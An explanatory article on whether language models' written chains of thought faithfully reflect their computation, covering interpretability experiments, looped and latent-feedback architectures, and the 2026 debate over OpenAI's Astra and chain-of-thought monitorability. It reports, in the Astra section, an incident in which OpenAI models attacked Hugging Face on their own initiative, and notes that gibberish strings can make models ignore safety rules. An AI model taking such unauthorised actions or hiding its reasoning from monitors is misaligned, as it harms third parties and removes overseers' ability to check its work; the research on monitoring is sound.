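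The expected steps can appear even in models that write no reasoning text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI, two designs that carry intermediate results as activations, both built on the small GPT-2 model. They converted each set of activations into its ten most likely tokens and searched those tokens for a complete solution. In one question, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, so they looked for 30, 40 and 70 in a valid order.

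| | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution found, right answers | 93% | 71% |
| Full solution found, wrong answers | 36% | 24% |
| Solution to another problem found, right answers (best of five tries) | 7% | 2% |

So when these models were right, they had mostly followed steps that a person would recognize. This is less surprising because they had learned from models that wrote out their steps. The search also worked less well on longer problems. For Coconut, it succeeded on 99% of correct two-step answers but only 38% of correct five-step answers. These results can't show that written reasoning is faithful, but they count against the idea that neural networks usually reach correct answers by methods people wouldn't recognize.

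Activations can also contain information that the text leaves out. Yuan (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning would go wrong. The classifiers scored 0.95 on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.79 at the first step, before any error had appeared. The faulty texts still expressed an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for the correct ones. The early signal may partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since models make more mistakes on hard ones. Yuan also found that inserting activations from correct reasoning didn't fix the mistakes and made the output incoherent.

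The last steps of a chain of thought may have little effect on the answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. Steps beyond about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain had little or negative effect. In Kudo and colleagues' algebra problems, by contrast, the last steps mattered most, probably because the model couldn't finish without them.

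Comparisons of this kind might eventually identify individual unfaithful texts. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks a model's activations through its layers as it writes and finds that they develop somewhat differently in faithful and unfaithful reasoning.

### Carrying a computation and describing it

Developers could try to train models to write more faithful text, but Levy and colleagues point out that the same tokens would then have to both carry the computation forward and describe it. The text most useful to the model's next pass might be repetitive, out of order or hard for a person to follow, and a clear narrative might leave out something that later passes need. DeepSeek met a small case of this conflict when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered the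 model's performance.

If a model writes a sentence about how it got an answer such as 340, each token of that sentence comes from another forward pass, which the sentence doesn't describe. The text also can't be complete, because a token carries far less information than the activations behind it. Someone would therefore have to decide which causes are important enough to include in a faithful text.

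The two jobs don't always conflict, and in the worked sum "17 × 4 = 68" can do both. Levy and colleagues suggest that models may tend to work this way because they first learn from human writing, in which words usually mean what they appear to mean. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward models for continuing to work this way.

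## Do the words mean to the model what they mean to a reader?

A sentence such as "17 × 4 = 68" can both carry a computation and describe it, but only if the model uses "68" to mean sixty-eight. The model doesn't have to use it that way, because a state only needs to be readable by the system that uses it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with another program for the Catalan numbers. It adds ten to every number before writing it down and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, then subtracts ten from 52 to give the right answer, 42.

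A reader who took these numbers at face value would think the program had gone wrong, because the usual rule applied to 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 gives 1,002. But an experimenter could detect the code by editing the list. If the experimenter changed the 12 to 13, the program would use it as a 3 and write 57 next instead of 52.

Words could work the same way. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase might encode something unrelated to reconsidering. They expect any real code to be far more complex than adding ten.

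### Search records from the wrong maze

In one experiment, models that learned to write reasoning unrelated to the problem solved it about as well as models that learned from correct reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The model receives the positions of the walls, the start and the goal, and has to write a path. Any path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall counts as correct.

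For the reasoning, the team used records from A\*, a standard search program. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it from the start and its distance from the goal if there were no walls. Suppose a cell at (3, 5) is 4 steps from the start and the goal is at (10, 9). The distance is 7 + 4 = 11, so the record reads "create 3 5 c4 c11". A "close" line follows when A\* explores the cell. Unlike English, these records have exact meanings, so a program can check every line.

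The team trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For some models, each maze came with the record of its own search. For others, the team shuffled the records, so each maze came with the search of a different maze but its own correct path. The table shows the percentage of new mazes that the models solved.

| Training mazes | Training text | Mazes like those in training | Long corridors | Open caves |
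|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| No loops | Correct records | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| No loops | Shuffled records | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct records | 56.2 | 19.9 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Shuffled records | 89.1 | 29.0 | 95.4 |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. The model trained on correct records sometimes found a correct path without writing a valid search. Among the random-wall mazes it solved, 81.1% of its records were valid. Reinforcement learning on the final path then raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid records fell to 43.4%.

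This result also complicates the idea of tokens as working memory. A model that imitates randomly shuffled records well will write text with almost no information about its own maze, so that text can't hold intermediate results for solving it. The text might help as filler tokens do, by allowing the model more computation, or it might have improved the training in some other way. The model also writes the path one move at a time, so the path itself can carry state.

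Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and shuffled records in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell as the share of shuffled records rose, then recovered as that share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. This may be because a model can learn to rely on records that are always relevant, or to ignore records that never are, but neither strategy works reliably when the two are mixed.

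We should be careful about applying this to large language models. The small models had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens and were not trained on human text, so the tokens had no earlier meaning for them. They also learned to write irrelevant records because the researchers trained them to imitate such records, whereas a reasoning model learns much of what it writes by trial and error.

The researchers' own test on a larger model suggests the opposite. They trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from human text, on 50,000 mazes with the search records written in English. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct records, 76.6% after training on shuffled ones and 78.2% after training on paths alone. Correct records beat shuffled ones on all five types of maze, and shuffled records did worse than no records on four. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results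 largely consistent with their others, since training on even shuffled records greatly improved the model. But the version trained on paths alone is a fairer comparison than the model before maze training, and it suggests that the irrelevant text mostly didn't help. Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before, which would make its high scores less informative.

Valmeekam and colleagues therefore argue only that reasoning tokens don't need a meaning that people can interpret, which leaves open the possibility that they sometimes have one.

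### Should anyone call the tokens "thoughts"?

Several of the same researchers argue in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) that describing reasoning tokens as thoughts is wishful, has little evidence behind it and gives people false confidence in the models' answers.

One example is the "aha" that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero's reasoning. When a person says "aha", something in their mind may have just changed. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, so its next forward pass differs from the last only because its input is one token longer. This overlooks the activations that produced the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme at a line break and use it several words later, and a model could similarly have detected a mistake before it wrote "aha", though we can't tell from the word alone whether it had.

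Their argument about false confidence is stronger. They describe an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which people judged answers they had no way to check. Participants were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they also saw the reasoning text or a summary of it. This is a problem whether or not the words mean anything to the model.

They also cite work by Bhambri and colleagues, who found that Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on wrong reasoning followed by right answers than after training on right reasoning. In a related study, training on R1's long, meandering texts improved other models' accuracy the most, but people rated those texts the least interpretable.

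Kambhampati and colleagues propose treating the tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because

P(right answer | prompt + addition) > P(right answer | prompt)

The added tokens don't have to make sense to a person. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that strings of gibberish can make a model ignore its safety rules, so text can have a large effect without any obvious meaning. But the formula applies equally to meaningful text such as "17 × 4 = 68". It describes what the tokens achieve without explaining how.

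Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts such criticism with the models' achievements, including an OpenAI model's solution to a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. These successes show that the tokens are useful, but not that they mean to the model what they mean to a reader, since the shuffled maze records were also useful.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may read as real reasoning. They compare these passages to cultural routines a model picked up from human writing, and warn that the resemblance may be accidental and may fade with more reinforcement learning. They recommend that people base their trust in an answer on an independent check, and that developers stop making the tokens look more human. Their objection doesn't cover research into how the tokens help the model, or an agent's tool calls, which must have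 a definite meaning outside the model.

### Can readers tell which sentences matter?

If a model uses its words as people do, a reader should be able to tell which earlier sentences led to a later one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school-level word problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again, always choosing its most probable token. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they concluded that the original had depended on the deleted one.

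In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of these earlier sentences it depended on:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres per sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
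- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The answer was C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the distance. Without C, the model began writing about what it should find first.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. They were right 29% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a technical background nor experience with AI made a detectable difference. They averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

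This test doesn't show that the words had private meanings. The distance was still in the original question after the researchers deleted B, so the model could presumably read it there. The test also measured effects on the next sentence rather than the answer, and deleting a remark about how to proceed can easily change the next sentence without affecting the calculation. The participants were probably looking for the source of a fact, but the model's next sentence often depended on something else.

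### Replacing a sentence and running the model again

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured effects on the final answer instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output and ten mathematics questions that it answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each question, with an average length of 144 sentences.

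At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the final answers, counting only those replacements that differed in meaning from the original. If *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that reach answer *a* with the original sentence, and *p*′(*a*) is the share with a different one, then

importance = Σ *p*′(*a*) · log₂(*p*′(*a*) ÷ *p*(*a*))

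A sentence that makes no difference scores zero. Suppose that with the sentence, 80% of continuations give 19 as the answer and 20% give 20, while without it, 40% give 19 and 60% give 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × log₂(0.5) + 0.6 × log₂(3), or about 0.55 bits.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work tended to score higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations seemed more important when the team interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. The results probably differ because a model that has written a plan will usually do the calculation anyway, so replacing one attempt changes little. This may also help explain why readers did so badly in the other study, since the right choice in the sprint problem was a remark about how to proceed.

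In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, for a total of 20. The correct answer is 19, because a base-16 six is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three. The model's chances of reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it began to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, worked out that this takes 19 binary digits, and wrote that this conflicted with the earlier 20. It then checked its arithmetic and explained that leading zeros don't count.

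The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. Blocking the sentence that proposed rechecking the 20 had a marked effect on the later sentences about the conflict and its explanation, as a reader would expect from the ordinary meaning of the words. A private code could in principle produce the same pattern, but only if it matched the English throughout. The study covers only 20 chains from one fairly small model, though the researchers also tried their methods on others.

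Replacing one sentence in a chain of thought can understate its importance, because the model may write the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) accounts for this by measuring the effect when the idea is also absent from the rest of the chain.

### What another model can read in the text

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* may seem to support the sceptics, since activations predicted a step's importance better than the words did. The researchers looked for the shortest set of steps that still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts. Using the model's internal signals, they reduced the reasoning before the point where the model could answer to between 18% and 31% of its length. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps from the text instead, the remaining sets were longer than when the researchers removed steps in random order.

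Classifiers that used the activations could tell important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the researchers also fed one model's reasoning text into a different model and trained a classifier on the second model's activations, and that classifier worked about as well. The second model received only the text, so the information must have been available from the words and their context. This counts against a code that only the original model can read. It's weaker evidence against a code that related models share, and three of the five models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. All the tests were in mathematics.

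Reasoning texts that have more effect on the answer also seem more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations, based on the results in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

### When reasoning text becomes hard to read

Most of these experiments used texts that people can at least follow. Reinforcement learning can produce stranger ones. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, which METR found in an evaluation, that includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Language drift is their term for a model's movement away from normal human usage. They measure it in much the same way as Bogdan and colleagues measure importance:

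drift = Σ *h*(*t*) · ln(*h*(*t*) ÷ *m*(*t*))

Here *h*(*t*) is the probability that a person would write the reasoning and answer *t* in response to a prompt, and *m*(*t*) is the probability that the model would. The sum is then averaged over prompts.

Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts no limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't make right answers less likely. This shows only that drift is possible. Training on fixed examples does set a limit, since the model has to keep giving those examples a reasonable probability. In their experiments, drift was greater under reinforcement learning when the task required behaviour the original model didn't already have. Separate runs also developed different habits, even when they started from the same model and used the same data. If drift went far enough, one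 model might be unable to follow the reasoning of another trained on the same tasks.

They also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without some loss of performance. But their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time. Each time the model becomes ten times less likely to give those wrong answers, its drift rises by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. A model that was always right would have infinite drift even if it reasoned in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers, and that the proof doesn't establish how much drift a practical task requires. So the proof gives little reason to think that keeping reasoning readable must reduce performance. R1's small loss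 of performance from the language reward is more direct evidence that it does, though only for one model.

Sullivan and Koller also describe a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of reasoning considerably reduced performance. They infer that the model could read those parts. That may be right, but filler dots can also improve performance, and they have no content to read. Deleting text from the middle of a chain also leaves the model with an unusual input, which could itself reduce performance. A better test would be to replace the odd passages with different odd passages of the same length. If performance still fell, the particular words would have to matter.

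Models can use some text that people can't. Zhu and colleagues had models compress text into a form that people couldn't read, and other models could still recover most of the information. But odd text isn't always a new language. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, so R1-Zero's switches between English and Chinese may not count as drift.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a text can make sense from one line to the next and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. Researchers disagree on how to measure legibility. Some ask people to judge it, and others use an AI judge, which may follow text that a person can't.

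### Is human language a special medium?

A model that can use almost any code may still favour ordinary words. Levy and colleagues suggest that models pick up a bias towards ordinary meanings from human text. In that text, working often leads gradually to the right continuation, and a code such as adding ten would go against this pattern. The model would also have to use some of its limited computation in each pass to encode and decode.

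The maze results fit this explanation. The small models, which had no such bias, did at least as well with irrelevant records as with correct ones, while Qwen3-8B gained more from correct ones. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence for the explanation. Levy and colleagues leave open whether language has any advantage over other ways of storing state, such as lists of numbers.

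The evidence so far suggests that models that first learned from human text use words with their ordinary meanings, at least in calculations and plans. Kudo and colleagues could identify the value of each variable in a model's activations shortly before the value appeared in the text. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, reasoning that contained a mistake changed many answers that the models had got right without written steps. Both results would be surprising if the words had nothing to do with how the models reached their answers. The evidence is much weaker that phrases such as "wait" and "aha" have their ordinary meanings, or that readers can tell which sentences mattered.

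The evidence is also weakest for the models trained most heavily with reinforcement learning, because outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading closed models. Editing a number or replacing a sentence requires access to the raw tokens, and Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show them.

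## Can a model carry its state in something other than tokens?

A standard transformer has to turn its results into tokens before its first layer can use them again. Other designs are possible, and Levy and colleagues leave open whether words have any advantage over lists of numbers for storing state. Researchers have built two kinds of model that do more of their reasoning in activations, and people often confuse the two in public discussion.

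Recurrent depth, or looping, runs the same layers several times within one forward pass. The model does more computation before it writes each token, but tokens still link one pass to the next. Latent feedback feeds the last layer's activations at one position into the first layer at the next, either alongside the new token or in place of it. This gives the model a second way to carry its state forward.

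### Running the same layers twice

Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026 and free for anyone to download, is one of the simplest looped models. As Raschka describes it, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through 22 layers. It then passes the results through the same 22 layers again before computing probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

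The model therefore stores the weights of 22 layers but applies 44. If one table lookup takes one layer, one run through the layers could follow 22 links of a chain, and two runs could follow 44. A chain of 100 links would still need written tokens, unless the model used a shortcut.

Looping saves memory for weights, since 44 different layers would have about twice as many weights to store. It saves almost no arithmetic, because each token still goes through 44 layers' worth of multiplication, and training has to compute the weight updates through both runs.

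Looping doesn't shrink the KV cache either. A layer computes its keys and values from the lists it receives. Layer 1 receives the tokens' initial lists on the first run, and lists that have already been through 22 layers on the second. The same weights therefore produce different keys and values on each run, and later tokens need both sets. If Qwen3-32B ran its 64 layers twice, its cache would grow from 256 to 512 KiB per token. The Nanbeige team tried sharing one set between the two runs, which halved the cache, but the model performed worse.

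The team also found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an ordinary one. A third run improved results too little to justify the extra computation, and more runs made training slower and less stable.

### How many loops?

Nanbeige always runs its layers twice, but the number of loops can also vary. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion weights that has two opening layers, four layers that repeat, and two closing layers. With *r* loops, each token passes through

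2 + 4*r* + 2

layers, which is 36 for 8 loops, 132 for 32 and 260 for 64. At the start of every loop, the repeating layers receive the output of the opening layers again, together with the result of the previous loop, so the original input stays available however long the model runs.

The model trained with a randomly chosen number of loops, so it learned to work with different amounts of computation. Whoever runs it can then set the number, or let it stop early when another loop barely changes the probabilities for the next token. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while scores in school mathematics and programming improved with more.

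Raschka describes another experiment, from June 2025, that suggests why looping helps some tasks more than others. Looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize, but it improved performance on multi-step math problems. This makes sense because facts are stored in the weights, and looping adds computation without adding weights.

Some designs run more loops on some tokens than on others. In the Universal Transformer of 2018, which introduced looping to transformers, a small trained function gives each position a probability of stopping after every loop. The position stops once these probabilities add up to more than a threshold. In Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, a small network called a router sets how many times each token goes through the shared layers, so the same word can get one loop in one sentence and three in another. Mixture-of-Recursions did worse than ordinary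 transformers at the smallest size tested, but at larger sizes it matched them and often did better.

The model from Geiping and colleagues can still write a chain of thought, even though the paper's title includes the words "latent reasoning". The loops run before each token, so the model can do more reasoning between one token and the next, but written reasoning keeps its role between passes. The whole earlier account of tokens as working memory still applies to a looped model of this kind. The tokens determine the contents of the cache, a single (longer) pass can rebuild it, and the sampled token is the only route from the last layer back to the first.

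The number of loops per token limits unwritten reasoning only if an early loop can never read what a later loop stored in the cache. Giving each loop its own cache slot ensures this, but sharing slots may not. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tried giving each token a fixed number of slots, so that later loops overwrite the keys and values of earlier ones. With ten loops and five slots, for example, the sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot. The next token's first loop can then attend to what the previous token computed in its sixth. That next token's sixth loop can pass a result to the first loop of the token after it, and so on. The chain of steps can therefore grow with the length of the text, without any of the results passing through a written word.

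### Is looping worth the computation?

A looped model may beat an ordinary one simply because it computes more. A model that stores 12 layers and runs them twice does about as much arithmetic per token as a 24-layer model, so comparing it with an ordinary 12-layer model gives it an unfair advantage. *SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, reviews earlier comparisons and finds that most had this problem.

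Schwethelm and colleagues did hold the amount of computation fixed, and the looped models performed worse than those without loops. Their results fit a rule in which running a layer *r* times helps about as much as having *r*^0.46 different layers, so two runs are equivalent to about 1.4 layers and four runs to about 1.9. But the looped models also had fewer weights, so they may have done worse because they had less room to store knowledge.

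*SMELT* matches the arithmetic per token, the number of weights and the size of the KV cache all at once. It can do this because its models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. Adding experts therefore adds weights but hardly any arithmetic. The table shows one matched pair.

| | Ordinary model | Looped model |
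|---|---|---|
| Layers stored | 12 | 12 |
| Layers run for each token | 12 | 18 |
| Numbers in each list of activations | 1,280 | 1,056 |
| Experts in each layer | 192 | 288 |

The looped model runs its middle six layers twice. Arithmetic grows with the number of layers run times the square of the list length, so the model uses shorter lists to offset the extra runs. The product is about 20.1 million with looping (18 × 1,056²) and about 19.7 million without it (12 × 1,280²). Shorter lists also make each expert smaller, so the model has more experts to make up for the lost weights. The researchers changed the shape of the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size.

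They trained pairs like this at four sizes, the largest with 54 billion weights, and the looped model predicted text better in every pair. They fitted curves to these results and estimate that looping reaches the same quality with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation, including 14.7% less at 10²¹ operations. The advantage was largest on code and grew with longer texts and more worked examples in the prompt.

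Running the middle half of the layers twice worked better than repeating the whole stack or using three or four loops. On the second run, the layers mostly strengthened what they had done on the first. They also attended less to the opening tokens, which transformers tend to attend to regardless of what those tokens contain, and more to tokens relevant to the text's content.

The saving is large enough to interest any company that spends heavily on training. But leading models take far more computation to train than these did, so whether it holds for them depends on the fitted curves staying accurate well beyond the data. The looped model in the table also probably generates text more slowly than its partner, even though both use the same amount of computation, because each token has to pass through 18 layers in sequence instead of 12.

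### Passing activations to the next token

Latent feedback addresses a different limit, which is that a sampled token can carry only about 17 bits back to the first layer. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points out that when software picks a token, the model has to commit to one continuation, though it could otherwise have carried several forward.

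A mild remedy is to skip the choice and feed back a blend. Instead of picking *all* after "So long and thanks for", as in the textbook example, the software could weight every token by its probability and give the first layer

0.44 × list(*all*) + 0.33 × list(*the*) + …

with a term for every token in the vocabulary. The next pass would then receive the information that *the* was a close second. Several research groups tried versions of this in 2025.

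Hao and colleagues at Meta went further in 2024 with Coconut, now the standard example of latent reasoning. The model writes no tokens during its reasoning steps. Instead, the activations from its last layer go straight into the first layer as the next input. After a set number of steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often find ordinary intermediate results in Coconut's activations, but that may not hold for larger models that learn by trial and error.

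Newer designs keep writing a token at every step and send the activations along with it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives the simplest formula:

uₜ = eₜ + W · rms(hₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the usual list of numbers for the newest token, and hₜ₋₁ is the last layer's output at the position before it. rms rescales that output to a standard size, and W is a grid of learned weights that converts the rescaled output into a useful form. The first layer receives uₜ. If W were all zeros, this would be an ordinary transformer.

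*Full-bandwidth transformer* (August 2026) gives the activations a larger role. They supply the main content of the input, and the token's own list of numbers acts as a gate that scales parts of that content up or down. The change takes two lines of code in the software that generates text, and the layout of the KV cache stays the same.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) adds more routes. A layer at the current position can read the outputs of individual stages at the previous position, including stages deeper than itself. The model also receives the final activations as input alongside the token, because they contain the whole set of next-token probabilities rather than just the one token chosen.

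The results so far come from small models. According to Raschka, a full-bandwidth model with about a billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems than an ordinary one, and was at least as accurate. We would expect this if some of the reasoning had moved from the text into the activations. But the difference disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't test whether adding layers would also have shortened the reasoning. Shorter text also doesn't prove that the remaining text is less faithful.

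### What happens to the claim about tokens

The designs differ most in how many layers a computation can pass through without going through a token. The table compares them for a 64-layer model over 1,000 steps, counting depth as Sheffield and colleagues do for each kind of design.

| Design | What the first layer receives at each step | Longest unwritten chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One token | 64 |
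| All layers run twice, separate caches | One token | 128 |
| Blend of tokens | A weighted average of token lists | 64,000 |
| Coconut | The last layer's activations | 64,000 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | A token and the last layer's activations | 64,000 |

The full-bandwidth transformer writes 1,000 readable tokens in the process, but this doesn't shorten the chain, because the model also carries state by a route that isn't written out. The text would look ordinary, and a reader couldn't tell from it how much of the reasoning had taken that route.

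Part of Levy and colleagues' claim still holds for a full-bandwidth transformer. Each activation depends only on tokens and earlier activations, so someone with the text and the model could reconstruct the full state. They would have to do it one position at a time, whereas an ordinary transformer can rebuild its cache in a single pass. However, an ordinary transformer needs written steps for long calculations because only tokens can carry finished work back to the first layer, and a full-bandwidth transformer removes that restriction.

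In Coconut, the model doesn't use tokens to carry its state during the reasoning steps, because it produces no text between the prompt and the answer.

Not every opaque memory has this effect. Mamba and DeltaNet are alternatives to attention that carry a block of numbers from token to token and update it each time. Software usually runs them one token at a time, but the same calculation can also be done for all positions together, because each layer's block depends only on what that layer received at earlier positions. Sheffield and colleagues therefore find only a moderate increase in depth for such models, which include Kimi-K3. The block works more like a fixed-size KV cache than a second carrier of state, because it holds results in the layer where they arose and doesn't send them back to the first layer.

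### Why training gets harder

Leading models aren't known to use latent feedback, despite its appeal. The main reason is that it slows training. A transformer learns from text that already exists, so every token is known in advance and the model can practise predicting all of them in a single pass. The same parallelism makes reading a prompt much faster than writing a reply. With latent feedback, the positions must be computed in order, because position 500 needs the last layer's output from position 499, which needs the output from 498, and so on back to the start.

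*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* describes the usual way around this, which is to guess the feedback and then improve the guess. The first pass runs over the whole text with no feedback. The second pass gives each position the last-layer output that the first pass computed for the previous position. A third pass uses the second pass's outputs in the same way.

In a text of three tokens, only position 1 is certain to be right after the first pass, because it has no earlier position to receive feedback from. On the second pass, position 2 receives the correct activations from position 1. Position 3 receives activations that position 2 computed without feedback, so it isn't right until the third pass. An exact result for 4,096 tokens could therefore take 4,096 passes. In practice, two or three passes come close, because the corrections quickly become small.

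This keeps the cost manageable. If a share *p* of the training updates uses one pass and the rest use two, and each pass costs the same, the average is

*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*

passes per update. With *p* = 0.5, training takes about 50% more computation for the same text. Generating a token afterwards costs about as much as in an ordinary transformer, since the previous position's output is already available. But reading a prompt takes extra passes. Speculative decoding would also lose some of its benefit, because the large model could no longer check several drafted tokens exactly in one pass.

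The shortcut also suggests that these models don't yet use feedback for long chains of reasoning. After three passes, an activation can reflect feedback that has travelled across at most two positions. If the result is nearly the same as the exact one, longer chains must add very little on the training text. A model with this depth could still learn to use long chains later, during reinforcement learning, when it generates its own text one token at a time. The published results don't show that this has happened.

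Coconut can't use the shortcut so easily, because its reasoning steps have no known tokens to start the guess from. The model has to run *k* unwritten steps one after another even in training, whereas it can learn all the steps of a written solution of the same length in parallel.

Training through activations, as Coconut does, also lets the small corrections that adjust the weights pass directly from one step back to the computation behind the previous one. When software picks a token between steps, the corrections can't pass back through that choice. Sheffield and colleagues worry that training through activations would shape them into whatever helps the next layer most, with no tie to meanings that people could recognize. Human writing also gives a model millions of examples of reasoning in words to imitate, but none of reasoning in lists of numbers.

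Looping avoids nearly all of these difficulties. All positions can go through the first run at the same time, then the second, so training stays parallel. This is probably why looping is closer to commercial use.

### The dispute over Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* turned this technical subject into a public argument at the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It described a new technique, recurrent depth, that had improved the model but meant that it and others like it would reveal less of their "thinking".

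*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

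Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that if OpenAI made looping normal, other companies might adopt it and take it further, until nobody could follow the models' reasoning. A model with two loops is close to an ordinary model with more layers, but a developer could use the same design with twenty loops.

The research on looping gives this fear mixed support. Nanbeige and *SMELT* both settled on two loops because more didn't justify the extra computation, and a group that trained models with 6 and 20 billion weights independently chose two as well. If that holds for the largest models, companies have little commercial reason to use many more. But *SMELT* also cites work by Prairie and colleagues in which the best number of loops rose with training computation, and leading companies have far more computation than any of these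 teams.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring models through their reasoning was becoming harder, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture.

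Pachocki was also one of many researchers who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to report how well their models could be monitored. It bases much of its argument on the fact that long chains of reasoning in a transformer have to pass through the written text. A few loops per token weaken that argument slightly, while latent feedback would remove its basis.

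His statement is consistent with Astra either using looping or not. OpenAI has never published the depth of GPT-4, but if it had 100 layers, Astra could have 200 ordinary layers, 100 that run twice, or 50 that run four times. Raschka notes that the statement therefore doesn't confirm looping, though he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of it.

The statement is strong evidence against latent feedback if OpenAI measures depth over a whole response, because feedback over a thousand tokens would multiply the depth by a thousand. If the company measures depth for one token at a time, the figure wouldn't cover routes from one token to the next, whether through feedback or through a shared cache. Pachocki didn't specify which he meant. The first reading is more natural, because a figure that left out those routes would do little to prevent the race he was worried about.

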